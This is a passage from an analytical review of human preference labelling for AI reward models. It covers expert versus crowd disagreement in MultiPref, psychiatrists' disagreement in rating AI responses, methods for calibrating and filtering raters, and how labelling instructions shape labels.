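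*Professional Experience Moderates Behavioral Performance and Sensorimotor-Related Cortical Activity During Scoring Decision-Making*, a 2026 study of aerobic gymnastics judges, linked judges' professional experience to brain activity related to sensation and movement while they scored. One possible explanation is that experienced judges mentally simulate the movements they watch. But the study compared expert judges with less experienced ones, not people who could perform the routines with people who couldn't. The researchers also caution against treating the experts' greater accuracy as an effect of experience. Even if simulation helps gymnastics judges, it may have no close equivalent in judging a contract or a piece of code.

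### Former practitioners

Many people who supervise or check professional work used to do it themselves. In Berg's circus study, described earlier, performers predicted the success of other people's acts better than managers did, although most of the managers had once performed. Berg checked the predictions against the reactions of 13,248 audience members.

A person's role at the time of judging therefore seems to matter, unless the people who became managers had always differed from those who kept performing. Berg's explanation is that performers have to both generate and evaluate ideas, while managers mainly evaluate them. A company recruiting raters would do better to ask when they last wrote code than whether they have ever worked as a programmer.

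The performers' advantage disappeared when they forecast the success of their own acts. It also shrank among performers whose weaker ideas had succeeded with audiences, perhaps because they had drawn the wrong lesson about what audiences like. Practice may need accurate feedback to improve judgment, and programmers usually get it sooner than novelists, since faulty code often fails when someone runs it.

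Berg asked circus performers to predict how an audience would react, and they were good at it. The fiction researchers asked trained writers which excerpt they themselves thought better written, and the writers disagreed with general readers about prompted AI. These results need not conflict, because a writer may know that most readers will prefer the smoother excerpt and still choose the other one. Asking the writers to predict the general readers' choices as well would show whether they misjudged popular taste or simply didn't share it.

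## How often expert and crowd raters disagree

Most preference labels concern everyday requests to a chatbot rather than unusual tasks like literary imitation. MultiPref, which Miranda and colleagues released in 2024, is the best public data for comparing expert and crowd labels on everyday requests. Its expert and crowd raters often chose different outputs. But two experts judging the same item also disagreed half the time, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between the groups comes from expertise.

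### MultiPref and its experts

MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons between outputs from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each one on a five-point scale, choosing a strong or slight preference for either output, or a tie. They also compared the outputs on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness (*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, 2025).

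*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that MultiPref's creators classified raters as experts partly by education, such as whether they had a bachelor's or graduate degree. A degree suggests domain expertise, but not that the rater has practiced the task or attempted the item. It can hardly matter on some prompts, such as one that asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift.

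The two groups may also have been more alike than their names suggest. Zhang and colleagues report that all the raters came from Prolific, which also supplied the general readers in the fiction study. They report 189 raters, while *RE-PO* (2025) reports 227. If there were 227, each labelled about 184 items on average, so a few raters with strong habits could noticeably affect either group's results.

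### Different winners, same ranking

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares labels from experts and crowdworkers, focusing on the 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The groups' labels differed on 23.6% of these items (about 680). On 9.2% (about 265), the groups picked opposite winners, and on the other 14.4%, one group picked a winner while the other called a tie. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and no other team appears to have repeated the analysis.

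Jha then ranked the six models by their win rates, once with the expert labels and once with the crowd labels, and got the same order both times. This can happen when disagreements in opposite directions largely cancel out. Suppose that, according to the crowd, one model wins 55 of its 100 comparisons and the next model wins 51. The experts reverse nine of the first model's results, turning five wins into losses and four losses into wins. It now has 54 wins and stays ahead if the second model still has 51. If all nine reversals had gone against the first model, it would have dropped to 46 wins and fallen behind.

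In MultiPref, the reversals mostly cancelled out. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. The gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, so most were at least as large as the biggest change in any model's win rate.

The ranking stayed the same partly by luck. Jha estimates that the two closest models had a 38% chance of swapping places. Jha also resampled the items and found that at least one model changed place in 28% of the resamples. The two figures must rest on different assumptions, because a whole ranking is at least as likely to change as one pair within it. Applying the assumptions behind the 38% to all five gaps gives about a 60% chance that at least one pair would swap. For ten evenly spaced models covering the same range of win rates, Jha estimates an 86% chance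 that the ranking would change.

Disagreements between expert and crowd raters can cancel out when their labels are combined to rank models. They cancel out less when the labels train a reward model, because it learns from individual items. The two groups could produce the same ranking of models even if reward models trained on their labels would favour different answers to many prompts.

### Why ties matter so much

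Jha used only the unanimous items because a group of two has no majority when its members split. Including the rest of the dataset requires a rule for splits, and the choice of rule changes the results considerably. Under the rule "A, then B, then tie", for example, a group's label is A if either rater chose A, otherwise B if either chose B, and a tie only if both chose tie.

| Rule for split groups | Labels differ | Opposite winners | Models that change place |
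|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out items with a split | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Count every split as a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| A, then B, then tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| B, then tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| A, then tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

The 9.2% and the 2.5% are both based on the same items, about 265 on which the two groups chose opposite winners. The 9.2% is out of 2,885 items, and the 2.5% is out of 10,461. The number of reversals stays the same because, when every split within a group counts as a tie, the groups can choose opposite winners only if both are unanimous. The 29.8% is much higher because, in that calculation, a single vote for A can decide a group's label.

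Only the last rule changes the ranking. Jha attributes the change to an imbalance in the dataset, which favours output B over output A by 1.78 to 1, and notes that the mirror-image rule does not change the ranking. Keeping only unanimous items avoids choosing a rule, but it drops nearly three quarters of the dataset, probably including many of the hardest comparisons.

### How much one group would disagree with itself

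The two experts on an item gave different labels 50.1% of the time. With that much disagreement, two pairs of raters from the same group would sometimes name opposite winners too, so the 9.2% is not strong evidence of a difference between experts and crowdworkers.

Suppose all four raters come from one group. On every item, two thirds of that group would choose the better-liked output, one sixth the other output and one sixth a tie. The chance that two of them agree is:

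(2/3)² + (1/6)² + (1/6)² = 1/2.

That is almost exactly the experts' rate. When a pair agrees, it has chosen the better-liked output 8/9 of the time, and each of the other two labels 1/18 of the time. If both pairs are unanimous, the chance that they name opposite winners is therefore:

2 × 8/9 × 1/18 ≈ 9.9%.

This rate is slightly higher than the 9.2% that Jha found between experts and crowdworkers. The result changes if some items are clearer than others. Suppose all raters agree on a quarter of the items and pick one of the three labels at random on the rest. Two raters still disagree half the time, but when two pairs of raters each agree internally, the pairs name opposite winners only 5.6% of the time.

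| | Experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref | One group, all items equally divisive | One group, a quarter of items clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters disagree | 50.1% (experts) | 50% | 50% |
| Both pairs are unanimous | 27.6% | 25% | 33.3% |
| Unanimous pairs give different labels | 23.6% | 20.4% | 16.7% |
| Unanimous pairs name opposite winners | 9.2% | 9.9% | 5.6% |

Ordinary disagreement within one group would account for more than half of the reversals in one of these examples and all of them in the other. Other mixtures of easy and hard items would give different figures, so the expected number of reversals can't be determined from the 50.1% alone.

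Jha's second dataset, MT-Bench, provides a rough comparison with MultiPref. Its labellers were mostly graduate students, and some of the benchmark's authors judged the same items as the recruited experts. On the 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. This is close to MultiPref's 9.2%, even though neither group was a crowd. The sample is small, so the margin of error is about 3.5 points, and the authors may have had their own ideas about what the benchmark should reward.

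The 23.6% compares pairs that had already agreed, while the 50.1% compares individuals, so the two figures don't show that experts agree better with crowdworkers than with each other. As *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) emphasises, labels combined from several raters are more reliable than single labels, so the two kinds of label need separate measures.

A fairer test would compare individual raters both within and between groups. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) defines a version of kappa that pairs a label from one group with a label from the other. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) explains that this cross-group kappa should equal the kappa within each group if the groups are interchangeable. For example, if two experts disagree on 50% of items, and so do two crowdworkers, then 50% disagreement between an expert and a crowdworker would show no sign of a group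 difference. If they disagreed on 56%, the extra six points would need an explanation. Researchers can do this calculation with MultiPref because it keeps each rater's labels.

Jha doesn't give the rate at which crowdworkers disagreed with each other, but the other figures suggest a minimum. The experts agreed on 49.9% of items, and both groups were unanimous on 27.6%, so the crowdworkers agreed on about 55% of the items where the experts did. If those items were at least as easy for the crowdworkers as the rest, the crowdworkers disagreed on at least about 45% of the whole dataset and may have been nearly as divided as the experts, who disagreed on 50.1%.

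### Signs of a real difference

The models' win rates contain some evidence that the groups do differ. If the six models appeared equally often, each took part in about 3,490 comparisons. Under the rule that Jha used for the ranking, 29.8% of the results reversed, which changes a model's credit by a full point. Another 15.1% changed to or from a tie, which changes it by half a point if a tie counts as half a win. If these changes were equally likely to help or hurt each model, the typical shift in a win rate would be:

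√((0.298 × 1² + 0.151 × 0.5²) / 3,490) ≈ 0.0098, or about one percentage point.

The actual shifts had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, nearly twice the calculated figure. Some of the excess could come from individual raters who labelled many items and had unusual preferences, since the calculation treats every comparison as independent. But the excess suggests that experts favoured some models slightly more than crowdworkers did.

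Jha's results with AI judges also suggest that expert and crowd raters differ as groups. Jha had three open-weight models, two from the Qwen family and one from Google, judge 2,500 items each. All three agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. If the two groups were random samples of the same population, a judge should agree with both about equally often. The judges' consistently higher agreement with the crowd is therefore better evidence of a group difference than the 9.2% of reversals.

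How often the judges agreed with each group doesn't show how the two groups' labels differed, or which group was right. For example, one group may have used the tie option more, and a judge that seldom calls a tie would then agree with that group less often. Jha suggests that the judges may have learned from crowd labels during their own training, but had no information about that training to test the idea.

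The lean is also small compared with the judges' inconsistency. They reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of items when Jha swapped the order of the outputs. The figures above cover only items that a judge answered the same way in both orders. When all items are included, the lean shrinks to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the judges the margin of error includes zero. An earlier, smaller run with one judge also missed the threshold that Jha had set in advance.

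### Specialists who disagree

Experts in the same profession can also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session in which they practised and discussed their differences, the psychiatrists used five-point scales to rate eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential for harm.

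The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the responses. It is 1 if the raters agree perfectly and close to 0 if the ratings depend almost entirely on who gave them and on chance. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, below the 0.40 that researchers commonly treat as the minimum for fair agreement. The psychiatrists differed more over responses about suicide than over those about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), with average deviations of 0.60 and 0.46 points.

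Agreement was lowest on how clearly a response stated the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Another gave 170 of the 360 a 4, including 163 that the first had given a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response recommended professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

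These correlations treat differences in general strictness as disagreement, so they probably exaggerate how often the psychiatrists would disagree when choosing between two responses, since a rater's strictness affects both responses equally. The strict psychiatrist would have given a 2 to both responses in about 85% of randomly chosen pairs (0.922²). That psychiatrist would have called those pairs a tie on this quality, so the two psychiatrists would rarely have picked opposite winners. Agreement could still be poor on pairs where only one response contains an explicit reminder. Because each of the three raters rated every response only once, the study also can't separate differences between psychiatrists from inconsistency within one.

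Experts' scores for the same work can change considerably over time. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals based on patents. When experts scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. The paper doesn't give the number of scores, which could be as few as eight. Still, if experts often depart from their own earlier scores, we should expect some disagreement between them even when they share a standard.

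The same researchers asked the experts to write down their criteria, then used them to try to make a language model imitate each expert's scores. Adding the criteria to a description of the expert's background made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for one. The experts wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have described what they thought they should value. They may also have relied on judgments that are hard to put into words. Experts' stated criteria may therefore not fully explain why they disagree.

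Experts can agree much more closely, as the trained writers did when they compared human imitations with those of a fine-tuned model (a kappa of 0.67). Jafari and colleagues note that in field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, the kappa for psychiatrists' agreement ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. A single figure for expert agreement in a field can therefore be misleading.

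### Error, criteria and taste

Raters can disagree because one made a mistake, because they apply different criteria or because they like different things. Zhang and colleagues looked for such causes by reading samples of items that raters had disagreed on in MultiPref and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset. They inferred the causes from the outputs without asking the raters, and could assign several to one item. They agreed moderately with each other about the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

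Researchers found mistakes in the outputs in 14% of the MultiPref disagreements and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. One HelpSteer2 prompt asks about an algorithm for finding a generator, a number whose powers produce every member of a certain set in modular arithmetic. An output recommends the sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for listing prime numbers. A rater who knows some number theory will probably reject it, while one who doesn't may be persuaded by its confident explanation. This disagreement is an example of *error* because the second rater would presumably change the label after learning what the sieve does.

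Carelessness also causes errors. *RE-PO* estimated how reliable each MultiPref rater was. It found that most were reliable and gave less weight to labels from a smaller group, though some of that group may have been careful raters with an unusual standard.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) give an example of *differing criteria* in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*. Someone asks how to get to campus. Output A mentions walking and the bus and compares their cost and speed. Output B recommends one option in a few words. A rater who gives most weight to covering the options and their cost scores A at 0.70 and B at 0.30, while a rater who gives most weight to a short, definite answer reverses those scores. Both have read the outputs correctly and could give a sensible reason for their choice. They might agree if they knew the person was already late for a lecture.

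Besides weighting qualities differently, raters can disagree about which output has more of a given quality. Pan's team examined 2,707 MultiPref labels using each rater's separate judgments of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. They predicted that a rater would prefer an output that was better on at least one of these and worse on none. The predictions were wrong 0.6% of the time when based on the rater's own judgments, and 28.8% of the time when based on the average judgments of the other three raters. Raters may have adjusted their separate judgments to fit an overall preference, which would make the 0.6% figure too low. But the 28.8% figure shows that raters who agree on a list of criteria can still choose different labels.

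Another MultiPref prompt asks for a refried bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. One output has a mumbling pot and a sizzle-hiss, and the other has singing skillets in a kitchen-bramble. Two raters could both know the poem well, agree that the recipe should be funny and usable, and still laugh at different lines. This is *differing taste*, which Zhang and colleagues found in 14% of the MultiPref disagreements. A degree in English literature might help a rater explain their choice, but it wouldn't make the other rater's choice a mistake.

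## Rater calibration

Calibration means getting raters to apply the same standard. It can correct a factual mistake about the sieve of Eratosthenes, or settle whether a person asking for directions to campus wants a list of options or one short answer. It is less suited to matters of taste, because training raters until they all find the same line of a nonsense recipe funny changes their preferences instead of measuring them. Most calibration procedures compare a rater with someone else, so raters in an informed minority can be misjudged as careless. Showing a rater the same item more than once avoids this problem, because it compares the rater's judgments only with each other.

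### Screening and known answers

Screening compares candidates' labels with the researchers' own before hiring. For InstructGPT in 2022, Ouyang's team checked how often each candidate agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which outputs were better. They also scored candidates' written answers to some delicate prompts from 1 to 7, and asked candidates for which groups they could recognise sensitive topics. The team aimed for about 75% agreement and a writing score of 6, but treated these as soft cut-offs.

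The writing test is unusual because it measured whether a rater could do the model's task. Candidates took it before labelling began and on different prompts, so they weren't attempting the items they would later label. The agreement tests favoured people who judged as the researchers did. Suppose the researchers are misled by outputs like the tidy, faulty median function on 30 of 100 screening items. A programmer who labels all 100 correctly would match them on only 70 and miss the cut-off. InstructGPT's screened contractors also agreed with one another slightly less often than the unscreened group did, so screening didn't make them noticeably more alike.

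Known-answer items are scored against an independent standard, such as a test that runs both functions, rather than the researchers' opinion. Developers can also mix them into ordinary work to catch raters who grow tired or careless after hiring. But short tests are unreliable. The table shows how often raters would pass if they had to get 80% of the items right.

| Rater's true accuracy | Passes with 8 of 10 | Passes with 32 of 40 |
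|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 70% | 38% | 11% |
| 90% | 93% | 98% |

A ten-item test keeps out most people who guess but lets in more than a third of mediocre raters. Even a long test covers only tasks with a settled answer, so a rater can answer every question about medians correctly and still have unusual taste in poetry.

Recent projects also check raters after collecting their judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, from October 2026, recruited people through Prolific and removed 151 of 972 judgments (16%) because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. An attention check, the simplest kind of known-answer item, shows that a rater was reading, but not that she could judge the answer. HelpSteer3-Preference checked labels rather than raters, keeping the labels that agreed most closely.

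Another common method is to have an expert relabel a sample of each rater's work. Liu and colleagues calculated how large the sample must be to tell a fully careful rater from one who guesses on some items. On three of their four datasets, it took between 100 and 500 labels per rater to reduce the risk of error to a reasonable level, even for an ideal test that used knowledge of how the whole population would split on each item. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, the expert would have to redo a few hundred of them. Liu's team point out that a company with that budget could hire experts to do the labelling instead, but would then need a way to check them.

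### Practice, feedback and discussion

In a practice round, raters label some items and then learn which label the trainer expected and why. This can correct misunderstandings that screening would only detect. For example, a rater who thinks "helpful" means "long" can learn of her mistake before her labels count.

The best evidence on rater training comes from performance appraisal, where managers rate employees. In frame-of-reference training, a trainer defines each quality to be rated, describes what poor, average and good performance look like, and has raters practise on examples. The trainer then compares their ratings with experts' ratings and explains the differences.

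Two meta-analyses found that frame-of-reference training, which teaches raters a shared standard, makes them more accurate. *Rater Training for Performance Appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) reported an average improvement of 0.83 standard deviations. *Rater Training Revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) covered more than four times as many studies and reported 0.50. With an improvement of 0.50, a randomly chosen trained rater would be more accurate than a randomly chosen untrained one about 64% of the time, compared with about 72% for 0.83.

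The later figure is the safer guide because it rests on more evidence. If individual raters' accuracy has a standard deviation of about 11 points, as assumed for the experiment proposed earlier, half a standard deviation is five or six points, roughly the size of the effect the experiment was designed to detect. But nobody has shown that the benefit carries over to preference labels. In appraisal studies, raters score each employee on several qualities, and some of the gain may come from using the scale properly, which matters less when choosing between two outputs. More encouragingly, Roch's team found some of the largest gains in differential accuracy, which reflects how well raters rank people on a given quality.

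These studies usually measured accuracy against experts' ratings, and the training taught raters to rate as experts do. If the experts share a blind spot, the raters will learn it and still score as more accurate. Training writers and general readers on the same sample judgments would probably also reduce their disagreement about prompted AI fiction, but it wouldn't show whose judgment was better.

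Discussion lets raters correct one another. One rater may point out that a tidy function fails on lists of even length, and the others can check. In *Working in Pairs* (2018), crowdworkers who could talk to a partner did better on three kinds of task, including transcribing audio, than those who worked alone. Most pairs used the conversation to point out things one partner had missed or didn't know. But the discussion did not improve the workers' later independent work on the same kind of task.

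Discussion also makes raters' labels less independent. If three raters talk and then all follow the most confident, their three labels carry no more information than one. *Reviewing versus Doing* (Zhu, Dow and colleagues, 2014) compared crowdworkers who assessed work in teams with others who assessed it alone. Teams did better than individuals, but combining several individuals' separate judgments generally did better than either, except when individuals had misconceptions about the work that discussion could correct. A developer could therefore collect labels first, have raters discuss only the items they disagree on, and keep the labels from before and after the discussion.

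Discussion does not resolve every disagreement between raters. The three psychiatrists described earlier practised together for 90 minutes but still disagreed about whether a response had to remind the user that it came from an AI. Their dispute was about what the criterion required, and someone had to settle that question.

### Testing raters against themselves

A repeated item is one that a rater labels twice without being told it is a repeat. Checking whether the two labels match requires no expert and no correct answer. It can also distinguish between the two explanations of the seven-to-three split described earlier. If ten similar raters each pick output A 70% of the time, each will repeat her choice 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If seven raters always pick A and the other three, who are programmers, always pick B, all ten will repeat their choices every time.

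Liu and colleagues use a simple model to turn the repeat rate into a measure of care:

share of repeats that match = ½ + ½η(1 − δ).

Here η is the share of items that the rater judges carefully, and δ is the chance that even a careful judgment is a guess. If δ is 0.1, a rater who is careful on 95% of items will repeat her own judgment 92.8% of the time when she sees an item again, and one who is careful on 80% will do so 86% of the time. If the two raters are instead compared with an expert, on items where careful raters and the expert each pick the more popular output 77% of the time, they will match the expert about 64% and 62% of the time. Telling them apart this way would take more than 20 times as many items as using repeated items, because careful raters also often disagree with the expert, which shrinks the gap between the two raters from about 7 percentage points to about 2.

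This advantage depends on careful raters having settled preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and made the same choice 68% of the time. In Liu's formula, that rate makes η(1 − δ) equal to 0.36. The raters could have been careful on only 36% of items, or careful on all of them but without a settled preference on 64%, and the repeat rate alone can't distinguish the two cases. Excluding careless raters would help in the first case but not in the second, where the inconsistency comes from the items.

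These raters had good reason to care about the answers, since the prompts came from their own ChatGPT histories and half of the answers drew on their own memories. Evidently, people can still change their minds about an answer they needed. But the 68% is approximate. With 75 comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 points, and more if some of the ten raters were much steadier than others. Moving from a slight preference to "about the same" also counted as a change, although the rater hadn't reversed her choice.

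The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on pairs where the rater strongly preferred one output. This excludes unstable labels without excluding any raters, but it also makes the model's task easier. The model's 72.8% accuracy therefore applies only to clear preferences, not to the full range of user requests.

Raters have no real preference about some items. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person had scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which someone had scored identical content at least 15 points apart, and judged that 25 of them reflected no real opinion. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were among those 25. Training raters on such items would waste effort, and a developer would do better to drop them.

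For routine checks, Ghafouri's team recommend repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and giving each rater at least 15–20 repeats. That is enough to find raters who answer at random, but not to rank the rest. For a rater who would give the same answer 80% of the time, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points with 20 repeats and about 8 with 100.

A rater who has attempted an item will probably remember it better, so when she is shown it again, she may repeat her first choice from memory and appear more consistent than she is. Repeated items also can't reveal whether a consistent rater is wrong every time, which requires items with known answers.

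### What filtering removes

Developers can use any of these checks to exclude raters, but different checks exclude different people. In the group with three programmers, a rule that excludes people who often contradict the majority would remove all three and leave a unanimous vote for A, while a rule based on repeats would remove nobody.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The result comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful it would be to answer various prompts, from 0 to 100. They were not choosing between outputs, and no prompt appeared twice. "Inconsistent" therefore doesn't mean that someone failed a repeat. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, the researchers calculated:

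inconsistency = variance of her scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of her scores.

A low inconsistency value means that a rater scored prompts on the same theme alike, which isn't always desirable. Suppose that, of five privacy prompts, two are about how to track someone secretly and three are about how to protect one's own phone. One rater scores all five between 90 and 100. Another gives the tracking prompts 90 and 95 and the others 10, 15 and 20. If a random set of either rater's scores has a variance of 900, the first rater's inconsistency value is about 0.02 and the second's is about 1.6. The filter would keep the first rater and remove the second, although only the second distinguished between the two kinds of prompt.

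The headline figure also seems to combine results from more than one filter. In the detailed results, majority verdicts changed on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts when the researchers drew raters only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The two counts together come to 18.7%, while removing the inconsistent half accounts for 11%. Keeping a random half would probably change some verdicts too, so a comparison with random halves would be needed to show how much of the 11% is due to inconsistency.

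The more consistent half also gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. Dropping the other half would therefore raise the overall average by about 6.6 points and remove a more permissive view of harm along with any noise. Ghafouri's team see the gap as evidence that unstable answers lean towards permissiveness. It could equally mean that permissive people draw more distinctions within a theme, and the measure can't separate the two explanations.

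Other scores in the same data are harder to explain as a rater's legitimate view. One rater scored a request to override a reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version of the same request at 0. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. Excluding raters for contradictions like these is easier to defend than excluding them for varied scores within a theme.

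Education, income, politics and past experience of toxic content explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency among 97 of the raters, so a developer can't avoid the problem by selecting raters by these traits. The result also suggests that filtering out inconsistent raters doesn't mainly remove one political or educational group, which is mildly reassuring. However, none of these measures shows whether a rater practises the task. Before excluding inconsistent raters, a developer could check whether they agree with one another on new items. Agreement well above chance would suggest that they share a standard, as programmers might, rather than that they are careless.

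Ghafouri and colleagues do not establish whether filtering out unsteady raters improves the reward model. Giving these raters less weight is milder than removing them, but it relies on the same measure and has the same bias if that measure is wrong.

### Learning by doing and by reviewing

Developers can train raters by having them do the task or review other people's attempts. *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) compared these approaches on difficult web searches, of which untrained crowdworkers solved about half. Some workers practised by solving extra tasks. Others tried a task and then saw an expert's solution, read expert solutions without trying the task, or checked other workers' solutions. Reading expert solutions worked best on nearly every measure. In a second experiment, checking other workers' solutions worked even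 better when the researchers showed only solutions above a certain length.

Practice alone seems to be a weak form of training, perhaps because a worker who uses a poor search strategy may never see a better one. Telling workers whether their answers are correct would help, but Gajos, who studied crowdworkers estimating the nutritional content of meals, notes that expert feedback is costly and hard to provide on a large scale. Zhu and colleagues found that crowdworkers who reviewed others' work did better on later tasks than those who had only produced work.

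A recent classroom experiment found no such advantage. Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas (2026), in *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?*, studied 220 students on a university algorithms course. The researchers chose hard problems that ChatGPT consistently got wrong and put one at the end of each of six assignments. Half of the students solved the problem, while the others asked ChatGPT for a solution, looked for errors and explained how serious they were. The researchers assigned whole study groups to these roles at random, and the two halves swapped roles after three assignments.

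The two groups had almost identical exam results. One question on the final exam needed the same insight as an earlier homework problem. Students who had solved that problem averaged 5.79 out of 15, and those who had evaluated a solution to it averaged 5.43. The margin of error on this difference is about 1.4 points, so either activity could still be modestly better. A similar question on the midterm was too hard to be informative, since the median score was zero in both groups. Dickey and colleagues stress that finding no significant difference doesn't prove the activities are equivalent. The two groups' homework also differed little, because everyone solved the other three problems on each assignment.

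The students who evaluated solutions scored about 6.3 out of 10 for their evaluations, even though they had two weeks and the problems were all ones the model tended to fail. Finding and explaining a fault in a fluent proof was hard even for people studying the subject. Choosing between two proofs may be easier, because raters can focus on the points where the proofs differ.

None of these experiments measured preference labels. Doroudi's and Zhu's later tasks and Dickey's exams tested whether people had become better at doing the work, and a person can improve at that without becoming a better judge of two outputs. The training also came well before the test and used other problems, so the results show the effect of practicing the task, not of attempting the item being judged. Dickey's design could measure the effect on labels if, at the end of each half of the course, both groups also compared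 pairs of new solutions, one correct and one faulty. The researchers could then see which group chose the correct solution more often.

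## Labelling instructions and whose standard they express

Raters can apply the same standard only if someone has chosen it, and developers choose much of it when they write the labelling instructions. One more sentence in the psychiatrists' guide, for example, could have settled whether a response had to remind users that they were talking to an AI. Clearer instructions can therefore remove some differences between experienced and inexperienced raters. But giving the two groups different instructions can create a difference that looks like an effect of experience.

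### What instructions contain

A full set of instructions lists the criteria, such as correctness and clarity, and ranks them in case they conflict. It also includes worked examples, a rule for ties and the order of steps, such as checking facts before comparing style.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) includes the rater instructions used to build a test of AI judges on questions about images. Raters first answered yes, no or "I don't know" to whether each response contained major errors or omissions, and briefly explained any problem. They then compared the responses on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, considering qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity. Unless a developer ranks such qualities, each rater has to decide whether a creative response can beat a more accurate one.

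These raters didn't have to write their own answers before labelling. A developer could require this, but whether it helped would depend on how often the raters' answers were right.

The permitted answers also affect the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey results change dramatically when researchers add an "I don't know" option. They also cite experiments in which people chose A over B directly but gave B the higher score on a numerical scale. When novices who can't judge a proof have to choose anyway, the developer can't distinguish their guesses from informed labels. Letting novices say they can't judge it would allow the developer to set those items aside.

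### Two guides, opposite labels

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired, has trouble concentrating and wants to know why. The table compares two of the possible responses on the three principles in the example.

| Criterion | Output A: see a doctor now, it may be depression, diabetes or even a brain tumour | Output B: please see a doctor, who will surely make you feel better quickly | Better output |
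|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Names possible causes | Promises a recovery that nobody can guarantee | A |
| Referral to an expert | Yes | Yes | Tie |
| Reducing anxiety | Frightening | Reassuring | B |

Suppose a rater starts with the most important criterion and moves to the next only if there is a tie. She picks A if her guide puts accuracy first and B if it puts reducing anxiety first, even though the outputs and her medical knowledge are the same. If the guide puts referral first, the outputs tie because both recommend a doctor, and the label depends on which criterion comes second. Three of the six possible orders lead to A and three to B.

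If the guide doesn't rank the criteria, raters will use their own ranking, and experience may influence it. A nurse who has seen missed diagnoses may put accuracy first, while someone who has waited for frightening test results may put reassurance first. Buyl and colleagues compare this freedom to the discretion of judges, who also weigh conflicting principles. But judges work within precedent and review, whereas a rater usually records only a choice of A or B.

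*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording which guideline a rater applied to each item. A developer could then see that the nurse and the former patient had used different criteria, and that neither had misread the outputs.

### A revision that raised agreement

Yasunaga and colleagues hired experts at $250 an hour and refined their instructions over several pilots. Some pilot raters had flagged debatable points, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil when the image didn't make it clear. The researchers therefore told raters to focus on major, objective errors. They also told them to count major omissions, so that "this is a photo of a person" would fail as a detailed caption. The instructions described three kinds of major error: misreading the image, faulty reasoning, and wrong or missing knowledge.

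After these changes, all three raters agreed on 75% of correctness judgments, up from 61%. When three raters split on a yes-or-no question, one of the three pairs still agrees, so agreement between two raters rose from about 74% (61% + 39%/3) to about 83% (75% + 25%/3).

For comparisons between responses, the rate of "non-disagreement" rose from 0.63 to 0.75. The term may mean that no two of the three raters picked opposite winners. It can't mean only that the three didn't all give different answers, because raters choosing at random between A, B and a tie would meet that standard 78% of the time.

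Higher agreement doesn't prove that the labels became more accurate, since a bad rule, such as always choosing the longer response, would also raise agreement. The revision narrowed the question, and raters may agree more because they have stopped reporting things that only some of them notice. For example, a mechanic might recognise the liquid as oil but not mention this because others would find the point debatable.

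The researchers don't describe randomly assigning raters to the old and new instructions, so practice during the pilots may have contributed to the rise. To measure the effect on accuracy, they would need to compare both versions on items with independently known answers.

Raters also have to fill gaps in the wording themselves. The published instructions define a reasoning error as "fully addressing the question with accurate reasoning and a consistent final answer", which describes a good response. The experts presumably understood what the researchers meant, but only because they already knew what a reasoning error was.

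### Changing how people express a preference

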